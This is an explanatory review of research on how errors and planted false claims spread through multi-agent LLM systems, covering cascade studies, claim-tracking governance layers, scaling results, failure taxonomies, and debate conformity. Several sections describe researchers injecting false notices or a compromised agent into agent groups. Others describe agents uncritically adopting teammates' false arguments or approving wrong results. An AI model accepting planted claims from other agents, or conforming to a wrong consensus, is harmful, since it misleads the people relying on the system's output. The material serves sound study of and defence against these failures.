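Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input did, and used these measurements to predict how sensitive a whole system would be to a planted error. Across three models and six ways of connecting agents, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured sensitivity, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The method did not require knowing whether the system was stable in the long run, which matters more for agents that run for weeks.

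### Six frameworks and an outdated notice

Xie and colleagues next used a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions in groups of three or four agents, each built with one of six frameworks. Coverage reached 100% in MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, and averaged 89% in LangChain. In chains, coverage rose one agent at a time. In groups with a hub, it jumped once the hub had passed the notice on. In groups where every agent read all the others' messages, nearly all agents had the notice by the third message.

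Xie and colleagues call this cascade amplification. As with the misread bar chart, though, only the number of agents relying on the error grew, not the error itself. Several groups included a reviewer, but the error still spread. A reviewer that sees only the other agents' messages has little reason to doubt a plausible notice about where some data is kept.

Their second finding is that, when there is a hub, a false claim spreads much further if it starts there. A claim that started with the hub reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When it started with a worker, coverage was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, so the hub's errors spread about ten times as far in LangGraph and six times as far in CrewAI. The model predicts the direction of this difference but not its size, as it gives a hub with three workers only a 1.7-fold advantage in the early rounds.

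The figures for workers are suspiciously low, since a single worker that adopts the claim makes up 25% of a group of four. Either the count left out the worker that started with the claim, or that worker often never stated it. In LangGraph the hub chooses who works next, so the worker that started with the claim may never get a turn. Part of the hub's apparent influence could come from choosing who speaks.

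The third finding, consensus inertia, has the weakest support. Xie and colleagues describe a growing resistance to correction as later work builds on an error. They measured how many rounds' worth of wrong material had accumulated before a correction: 1.0 when it came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These numbers would rise even if agents accepted every correction immediately.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) provides better evidence that late correction is harder. Singh and Pawar built a one-way chain of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer) that turned company filings into financial reports, and they altered 346 numbers after the first stage. For example, a wrong cost figure would become a wrong growth rate in the analyst's output and then a confident sentence about cost pressure in the writer's. When GPT-4o judged the outputs without seeing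 the filings, it caught 72% of the altered numbers in the researcher's output but only 51% in the final report.

An error may become visible only several steps after it was made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original mistake and the first symptom. Because all of these runs failed, they don't show how many other mistakes disappeared without causing a failure.

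### A chain that improved its answers

In *Hallucination Cascade*, many mistakes disappeared. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They planted no false claims in the main experiment. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split the answers into individual claims, compared these with reference facts, and combined the result with a language model's judgement to produce a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

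In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, an amplification factor of 0.644. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.837. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains.

They also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what had happened to each:

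| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 35.2% |
| Kept an unsupported claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened an unsupported claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an unsupported claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was about five times as common as amplification. But some of the improvement came from saying less, which may also explain the small loss of accuracy.

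The main experiment can't show how much of the fall was due to the chain itself. The average scores for the three models match the averages for the three positions exactly, so GPT-5.3 must always have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama may just write answers that score well. In a smaller test with the models in different orders, chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Both GPT-5.3 results are clearly below the 0.42 it scored when it wrote first, so more than half of the fall remains when Llama isn't last. Accuracy in the two chains ending with GPT-5.3 was 0.789 and 0.791, so the slip in accuracy may have had more to do with Llama than with the length of the chain.

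The score is also hard to interpret. The first agent's answers got 0.42 for hallucination and 0.79 for accuracy, which can't both be shares of the same claims because they add up to more than one. The formula includes a penalty for resembling known kinds of hallucination, and this penalty stays above zero even for a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly. A factor of 0.644 is good evidence that the answers improved on this measure but weaker evidence of how much, and it doesn't mean that 36% of the errors went away.

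### Why both results can be right

The biggest difference is probably where the errors came from. When one model makes a mistake about photosynthesis, the next often has the knowledge to correct it, but nothing in a model's general knowledge contradicts a notice that some company's data has moved. Researchers also tend to plant plausible errors, whereas many natural errors are easy to spot.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, by the same lead author as *Hallucination Cascade*, describes an experiment in which six agents read each other's answers for five rounds. With only natural errors, the final hallucination rate was 0.94 times the starting rate, though the paper reports this factor as 1.00 elsewhere. In the same setup, when one compromised agent planted false claims in the first round, the factor was 1.28. A group whose natural errors stay roughly level can therefore still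 amplify planted ones.

The agents also had different jobs. In the chains that improved, every agent answered the same question and could compare earlier answers with what it knew. In a software project, the engineer starts from the architect's decision and isn't expected to reopen it. In Gong and colleagues' handoff tests, some receivers even cited the right evidence before adopting the sender's wrong conclusion.

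Finally, the two studies measure different things. Suppose an agent writes 20 claims, eight of them false, including one that was planted. The next two agents correct four of the other false claims but keep the planted one. The share of false claims falls from 40% to 20%, which *Hallucination Cascade* would record as a clear improvement. All three agents still rely on the planted claim, so *From Spark to Fire* would record 100% coverage. If the company chooses its database based on the planted claim, the second measure matters more.

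Automated scoring can distort either kind of count when agents discuss each other's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a travel-planning experiment with three agents. An agent that warns "the booking agent has the wrong city" has to mention the wrong city, and a careless scorer would count that warning as a spread of the error. Xie and colleagues excluded such rejections in the framework tests, but their codeword test checked only whether the codeword appeared.

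### Tracking where each claim came from

The first remedy, which Xie and colleagues call a genealogy-based governance layer, sits between the agents and reads every message before it is delivered. It splits each message into single claims and records where each one came from, what it depends on and whether anything has confirmed it.

A small language model compares each new claim with the confirmed ones. If the claim follows from them, it passes. If it contradicts them, the layer holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, the layer removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts cause most of the difficulty. The Speed setting, which uses the fewest resources, passes them on labeled as unverified. The Balanced setting checks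 them against outside evidence if they come from a hub or another influential agent, and the Strict setting checks them all.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer against planted claims in three of the frameworks, since someone who plants a claim on purpose succeeds far more often when it looks like part of the normal work. They compared it with simply asking agents to review their own messages before sending them:

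| Method | Runs without the false claim in the final product | Tokens per usable, clean result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 57,600 | 218 |

Strict uses almost three times as many tokens as Speed and keeps five more runs in every hundred clean. In a separate comparison, runs without any defence used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds each, and only about 2% stayed clean. The 89% is an average, and the layer did much worse in some settings. With LangGraph and one type of planted claim, Speed kept only 58% of runs clean, and with another type even Strict kept only 77% clean.

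Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but turned off the blocking and rewriting, only 3% of runs stayed clean, and the system still used about 35,000 tokens. A company whose monitor flags doubtful claims but still lets the messages through might get almost none of the benefit while paying most of the cost.

The layer slows the spread of an error but doesn't bring it below the threshold. In an AutoGen group where everyone read everyone, Speed reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05 and final coverage from 76% to 17%. But βρ(A) was still 0.15 above δ, so a small error would grow by about 15% a round and double in five rounds, compared with growth of 68% a round without the layer. The short tasks in these tests ended before this growth mattered, but a group that runs for weeks would need a further safeguard, such as a regular check of everything in the shared record.

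The layer also needs a source to check claims against. In these tests, this was a knowledge base the researchers built themselves. Without such a source, the layer can detect that a claim is new but can't determine whether it is true.

Checking early also helps. When Singh and Pawar put a check after every handoff in their financial chain, 16% of the altered numbers survived, compared with 61% without checks. The first check alone caught 75%, and all of them together caught 77%. With a single check at the end, 58% survived, but this comparison isn't quite fair because the final check could only flag errors, not correct them. A checker with access to the source figures could still find 67% of the altered numbers in the final report, so a final check that could send the report back might do fairly well. Reports checked after every handoff were rated less internally consistent than those with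 only a final check (3.93 out of 5, against 4.44), largely because agents often deleted a wrong number without putting in the right one.

### Asking before passing it on

Many bad handoffs contain no false claim at all. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators go through 824 logs of agents working together and sort the errors that occurred between them:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
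| Signal corruption | 36.8% | A wrong number or a broken data format |
| Data gap | 29.1% | A missing unit or condition |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | Two agents use one name for different things |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | An agent gets a task it isn't suited to |

Asking a question might help when a message leaves out a unit, a problem that a record of confirmed claims would do little to fix. Lin and colleagues built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message one agent passes to another and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. For example, if a planner writes "keep the budget under 500", AgentAsk could ask which currency is meant and whether the budget covers the whole trip.

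They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's questions, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards or penalties. A question earned a reward if no further question was needed at that handoff, and a penalty otherwise. A correct final answer earned another reward, and repeated questions brought an extra penalty. Without the penalties, a model could learn to question everything.

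Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing systems and tested them on five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, for example from 78.5% to 81.8% in a system called GPTSwarm. The abstract's figure of "up to 4.69%" comes from a version in which GPT-5 asks the questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAsk's small model increased running time by 8% and cost by about 5%, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5. Accuracy was 94.9% with the small model and 95.1% with GPT-5, a difference well within the variation between runs.

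These gains are in final scores, so they aren't direct evidence that fewer errors spread. The closest measure is how often one question settled a problem at a handoff. This happened for 83% of data gaps and 75% of signal corruption problems, but only 58% of referential drift problems and 50% of capability gaps.

Asking the sender works best when it has the right answer but omitted or garbled it. An agent that relies on the outdated notice about the data source would probably confirm it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that AgentAsk can't fix errors that start as an agent's own hallucination. Those errors have to be checked against a source outside the group. Yu and colleagues tried something similar by retrieving documents for the one agent they identified with their model as the weak point. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

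## Whether adding agents multiplies errors

Groups of independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent in the study behind the common warning that they amplify errors 17.2 times. Google Research announced the 17.2 figure in January 2026 in the post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026). Kim and Liu explained that "errors cascaded unchecked", but the independent agents never exchanged messages.

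### One agent against four kinds of group

The study first appeared in December 2025, and a journal published it the next year under a new title. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Four benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in the game Minecraft, and the revised study added software repair and command-line tasks. The groups worked as follows:

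- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step combines their results.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator gives work to three agents and combines what they return, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

Every setup had the same tools and, on average, the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Without matched budgets, a group might do better just because it used more tokens. But matching also leaves a group with fewer tokens per turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, with roughly 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid group took 44.3 turns, with roughly 110. The results therefore show the effect of dividing a fixed budget among agents, and may differ when adding agents also increases the total budget.

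### Where 17.2 came from

The revised study separates two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On the original four benchmarks, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and so failed on 53.4%. Independent groups failed on 63.0%, which gives a factor of 63.0 ÷ 53.4, or 1.18.

The trace-level factor is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on traces, the logs of what agents did. It is much larger:

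| Setup | Failure rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The task-level column follows from the success rates in the first version. The revised study puts that factor at about 1.1 to 1.3.

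The first version had only one formula, which divided the group's probability of failure by the single agent's. That formula can't produce 17.2, because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, and even a group that failed every task would have a factor of only 100 ÷ 53.4, or 1.87. Section 4.4 of that version gave a 95% confidence interval of 14.3 to 20.1 for independent groups, but no counts of errors or wasted steps from which a reader could recompute the factor.

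If the factor measures extra work, a value as large as 17.2 is at least possible, even though total turns rose by only 58%. For example, if a single agent wasted half a turn per task on average, an independent group would waste 8.6 turns. These groups took only 11.4 turns in total, so the single agent can't have wasted more than about two-thirds of a turn (11.4 ÷ 17.2).

Even on this reading, other results in the same section are hard to reconcile with the 17.2 figure. Independent groups made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, whereas the other groups made 22.7% fewer on average. Kim and colleagues also sorted errors by type and found no coordination failures in independent groups, which had nothing to coordinate. It would be odd for these groups to lose the most work to coordination failures when they had none. The 17.2 figure therefore deserves little weight. The revised abstract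 omits it and says only that groups without central checking tend to propagate errors more.

There is also a simple limit on how much three separate agents can multiply failures. In the worst case, a mistake by any one of them ruins the result. If each makes a mistake on 10% of tasks, and their mistakes are independent, at least one does so on

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

of tasks, a factor of 2.7. The factor can never exceed three if each agent is as reliable as the single agent it replaces. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves the general version, in which n agents can raise the probability of failure at most n-fold.

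### Missing correction

Independent agents never read each other's work, so they form no feedback loop, and the threshold for a false claim to keep circulating among cooperating agents does not apply to them. Kim and Liu define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which measures propagation rather than amplification.

The extra failures probably have three causes. The most important is that nobody corrects an agent before the final step combines the results. A worker with a wrong revenue figure might base an entire analysis on it, whereas an orchestrator could send the figure back after the first round. Each agent also has a smaller budget than a single agent would. Finally, the agents' errors may be correlated, so that two of the three give the final step the same wrong answer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a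 theoretical paper, identifies reducing this correlation as one way to make larger groups useful and says that adding agents alone is unlikely to help.

Even with central checking, centralized groups failed about as often overall as the single agent and took nearly four times as many turns. Decentralized groups did slightly better on average, though whether debate improves answers depends on how the agents debate.

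### Financial analysis and Minecraft

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the change in success rate is relative to the single agent, so a rise from 30% to 45% counts as a gain of 50%. The last column gives the task-level factor for the best and worst kinds of group.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Change with a group | Task-level factor |
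|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% | 0.96 to 1.16 |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% | 0.91 to 1.19 |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | −70% to −39% | 1.51 to 1.92 |

In financial analysis, even the independent groups cut failures by about 31%. One agent can examine revenue while another examines costs and a third compares competitors, and none needs the others' results to start. In the Minecraft tasks, each crafting step uses up materials and changes what the next step can be. If agents split such a plan, each must keep track of what the others have used. Kim and Liu argue that communication took up budget the agents needed for the plan itself.

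Groups help less as the single agent improves, which is the most robust pattern in the study and the source of its new title. Gains shrink once one agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This result survived a stricter analysis that allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark, but the finding that groups do worse on tasks with many tools did not. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds on 80% of tasks can improve by at most a quarter, while one at 30% could more than triple its score.

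*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) later tested for the pattern in customer service. It compared groups with single agents in 12 combinations of model and subject area and detected no link between capability and the gain from a group, though the results varied too much to rule one out. Only one combination, GPT-5 nano on retail tasks, had a capability score below 45%. By the rule it should have been a good candidate for a group, but it did 23.3 percentage points worse with one.

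### Stronger models and larger groups

Kim and colleagues also ran three newer models on the web research tasks. Using independent agents lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 35%, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 40% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 36%. Their failure rates changed by factors of 1.18, 0.94 and 0.97, so independent agents don't reliably multiply errors even on the same benchmark. In the added software repair tests, the factor for independent groups averaged 1.16 across nine models, though each model attempted only 20 tasks.

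Weak models seem to benefit least from larger groups. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently lost accuracy as agents were added. With models about ten times larger, accuracy could rise at first, but it then fell sharply on reasoning tasks such as abstract algebra. It held up better on knowledge tasks. These results complicate the rule that weaker agents gain more from working with others. An agent may benefit only if it is capable enough to use another's work but still needs the help.

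Much larger groups can do well when the budget grows with them. In *Agensh* (2026), researchers gave between 1 and 128 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to work on five demanding software tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On a task involving the document converter pandoc, 1,024 agents passed 55.1% of tests, compared with 33.9% for one agent. Every group had the same time limit, so larger groups could do far more computing. Across the five tasks, the average share of tests failed with 128 agents was 0.88 times the share with one, a modest improvement for up to 128 times the agent-hours.

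One broken agent does not necessarily make a group perform worse. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and don't wait for any particular agent to finish. When researchers added an agent that returned only error messages to a group of seven healthy ones, the group still scored 19.4%, the same as without it. But the broken agent published nothing, so the healthy agents had no false claim to adopt. An agent that confidently published wrong findings would be a harder test.

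### How often agents fail to check each other

Success rates show how often groups fail but not why. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined traces of failed group work and identified 14 ways for a group to fail. Researchers often use this taxonomy to explain failures. The collection grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), but the shares below come from the original analysis of more than 200 traces, as reported in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

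| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent disobeys its instructions or has no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent ignores a message or wanders off the task |
| Verification | 21.3% | Nobody checks a result, or a check approves a wrong one |

About a fifth of the failures belong to the category for poor checking, which also includes stopping too early. The share that agents pass on to each other is harder to determine. The combined 58% for the last two categories would be a misleading estimate, because misalignment covers many problems unrelated to spreading an error. The taxonomy has an entry for ignoring another agent's input but none for believing false input. A planted notice that every agent accepts could be classified under verification, or under specification if it was in the first agent's instructions.

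In a forecasting example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the last committed to a confident number anyway. The researchers classified this as inadequate checking, but the agents were also equally at fault for treating weak evidence as a premise.

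The shares also depend on who labels the failures and on the kind of system studied. Language models labelled the full collection, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that such judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they see the same response and the same correct answer. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when each agent keeps its own private context, three of the 14 failure types in that study don't arise and new types appear.

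Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove these failures, because even capable members can fail in a badly organised group. Tests on newer models offer some support. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to investigations by Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Misalignment accounted for 32.3% of the failures, not far below the original 36.9%. Incorrect verification, where an agent approves something wrong, accounted for only 9.1%, but it distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type:

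| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Some of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has both verified incorrectly and failed the task. The successful runs may be more informative. In half of GPT-OSS-120B's successes, a check approved something wrong, so either a later step corrected the mistake or the final answer didn't depend on it.

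## Debates that settle on the wrong answer

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, hoping that agents would catch each other's mistakes. In later experiments, a simple vote among agents that don't see each other's answers has usually done about as well, and debate can make a group's answers less accurate even as the agents come to agree more.

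### Answer, read, revise, vote

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent gets the question again, together with its own answer and the others' answers and reasoning.
3. All the agents revise their answers at the same time. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Steps 2 and 3 form a feedback loop, because an agent's answer influences the others' answers, which it then reads. The loop can spread a correction as well as a mistake. Suppose four of five agents forget to convert minutes into hours. The fifth can point out the mistake, and the others can check the conversion and correct their answers. But the fifth also reads four worked solutions that reach the same wrong number, and may conclude that it made the mistake.

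The danger is greater when the agents are copies of one model, since copies make correlated errors. Suppose someone asks five copies whether a coin dropped from a skyscraper could kill a pedestrian. It couldn't, because air resistance keeps it slow. If three copies repeat the myth, the other two read three fluent explanations of it, worded much as they would have put it themselves. The agreement looks like confirmation, but it all comes from the same training. Estornell and Liu analysed this echo chamber mathematically in 2024. According to the summary in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), they found that debates often converge on the majority's opinion, even when that opinion is a common misconception. ReConcile (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2024) holds the discussion among different models instead.

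### Why talking may add nothing on average

A debate combines talking with voting, and Choi and colleagues wanted to know which of the two produces the gains. In their mathematical model, an agent holds a number of points for each possible answer. If it has a points for the right answer and b for the wrong ones, it gives the right answer with probability p = a ÷ (a + b). It then reads n answers, including its own, and adds one point for each. If c of them are right, its new belief in the right answer is

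(a + c) ÷ (a + b + n)

Suppose all the agents start with the same points and read everyone. Each answer is then right with probability p, so c is np on average. Since a equals p(a + b), the expected new belief is

(p(a + b) + np) ÷ (a + b + n) = p

The exchange does not change the expected belief, and neither do any later rounds. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because the expected amount after the next bet is always the current amount.

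Take three agents choosing between a right and a wrong answer, each starting with three points for the right one and two for the wrong one. Each is right with probability 60%. After one exchange, there are four possibilities:

| Right first answers | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer | Chance that a vote is now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% |
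| 1 | 28.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% | 31.6% |

The probability-weighted average of the new beliefs is exactly 60%. A majority vote on the three agents' first answers would have been right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a vote after the exchange. The whole improvement over a single agent comes from the vote, and the exchange slightly reduces it. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time.

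Belief in the right answer stays flat on average but shifts within individual debates. When all three agents start with the wrong answer, their belief in the right one drops to 37.5%, and nothing in the model pulls it back towards 60%. Other debates drift upwards and offset these drops. In effect, the loop gain is one on average. After two exchanges, 23% of debates lean towards the wrong answer, although none did at the start.

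Beliefs also become harder to change as points accumulate, because each exchange adds three points to a total that grows from five before the first exchange to 62 before the twentieth. A few wrong answers early on can therefore permanently decide a debate's outcome.

The model gives every answer the same weight, however good the reasoning behind it, and this assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion. Belief in the right answer will rise if sound arguments persuade agents more often than unsound ones, and fall if confident but unsound ones are more persuasive. The proof explains why debate need not help, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

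### Voting against debating

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgements of helpfulness. The average accuracy was:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two-round debate | Five-round debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
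| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate fell furthest behind voting on arithmetic, where Qwen agents were right 99% of the time when they voted but only 67% of the time after five rounds of debate. Debate did slightly better than voting on a few benchmarks, including medicine for Qwen. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods performed almost equally on four benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues also describe the accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round, as the model predicts. This was true on most benchmarks, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% after the first exchange to 40% after the fifth. The series also leaves out the effect of the first exchange, because it starts after the agents have read each other's responses once. On arithmetic, that exchange clearly did harm, lowering a Qwen agent's accuracy from 81% alone to 54%, after which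 it stayed roughly flat.

Some early reports that debate beats voting may have been due to how final answers were extracted from the agents' responses. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%. When they had agents write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

### Ten agents and their second thoughts

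Agents may also improve just because they get a second attempt. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten copies of the same model, which was Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B. The agents answered alone in the first round, revised their answers twice and then voted. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

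They compared debate with two controls. In self-correction, agents got the same instruction to revise but saw only their own earlier answer. In the noise condition, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether extra text is enough to change their performance. The teams' accuracy after the final vote was:

| Questions | Model | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
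| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in every comparison and used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. Some of the other differences may depend on the settings, since debate's six-point deficit with Qwen on MMLU-Hard disappeared when the researchers made the model's answers more random.

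The noise consisted of coherent solutions to other problems, which could have reminded an agent of a useful method. Still, using it helps separate two effects in Ministral's poor result on GSM-Hard. Compared with self-correction, irrelevant text lowered the score by 17 points, and replacing that text with teammates' work on the actual problem lowered it by another 11.

Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways in which these debates fail, the first of which is conformity. In the final round, up to 85.5% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers. This rate seems to include agents that already held that answer, so it measures agreement more than conformity. In a further test with a reasoning model, 94% of agents counted as matching the majority, but only 6% changed their answer in the second round.

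The second failure, called contextual fragility, occurs when reading other agents' work disrupts an agent's own correct reasoning. In the final round on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had been right switched to a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 7% for Qwen. In 56 of the 100 cases where Ministral's self-correction succeeded but its debate failed, most of the agents had been right before the debate began.

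In the third failure, consensus collapse, at least one agent gives the right answer but the vote discards it. At least one Ministral agent was right on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the team was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap means little on multiple-choice questions, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94% of the time. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was wider with self-correction than with debate.

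Comparing individual agents with their teams gives better evidence that debate weakens the vote. On GSM-Hard, individual Llama agents were right more often after debate than after self-correction (36.9% against 32.2%), but their teams were right slightly less often. Voting added 2.4 points to accuracy after debate and 8.8 points after self-correction. Qwen agents showed the same pattern. Voting works by cancelling out different mistakes, and the agents' mistakes are more alike after debate.

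A larger model didn't solve the problem. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, 96.5% of agents agreed by the end, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate still scored 4.4 points lower than self-correction.

### How many changes are conformity

An agent that switches to a teammate's answer might have switched anyway. To measure this, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. For 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, each agent made three separate second attempts, all starting from its own first answer. On these questions, 36.9% of the first answers were right.

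| What the agent saw from the others | Changed its answer | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted a teammate's answer when it saw its teammates' answers without their reasoning. This applied to 39.4% of the changes in the answers-only condition. More than half of the agents that changed their answers in that condition had also changed them when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer.

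The 39.4% figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Some agents may have kept their answer once and changed it the next time by chance. Others may have wavered alone but still followed their teammates after seeing their answers. The wording of the request also matters. On another set of questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

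Conformity did slightly more good than harm. Of the 960 cases, 349 went from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong, while the rest swapped one wrong answer for another. What matters most is how many teammates are right. In a test where Hao and colleagues chose the answers of an agent's four teammates, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Teammates with the right answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
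| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A debate usually settles on the right answer when three agents support it, but rarely when only one does. The first round is very important because the remaining agents tend to join an early majority, whether or not it is right.

Reasoning can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a teammate's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer. This rose to 78% when the answer came with generic text that didn't help solve the problem, and to 87% when it came with a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harder to mislead. It adopted the wrong answer 20% of the time when it saw only the answer, 12% with the generic text and 37% with the false argument.

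Across all 4,900 questions, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether agents reconsidered alone or after seeing each other's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. As with the Llama teams, better individual answers did not lead to a better group answer.

### Facts that only one agent has

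In all these debates, every agent has the same information, so a vote can replace the discussion, but this doesn't work when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All of them know three advantages of the first flat. The second has four advantages, but each agent knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent therefore sees three advantages against one, and a vote without discussion would choose the first flat. If they pooled their facts, they would see four advantages against three and choose the second. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

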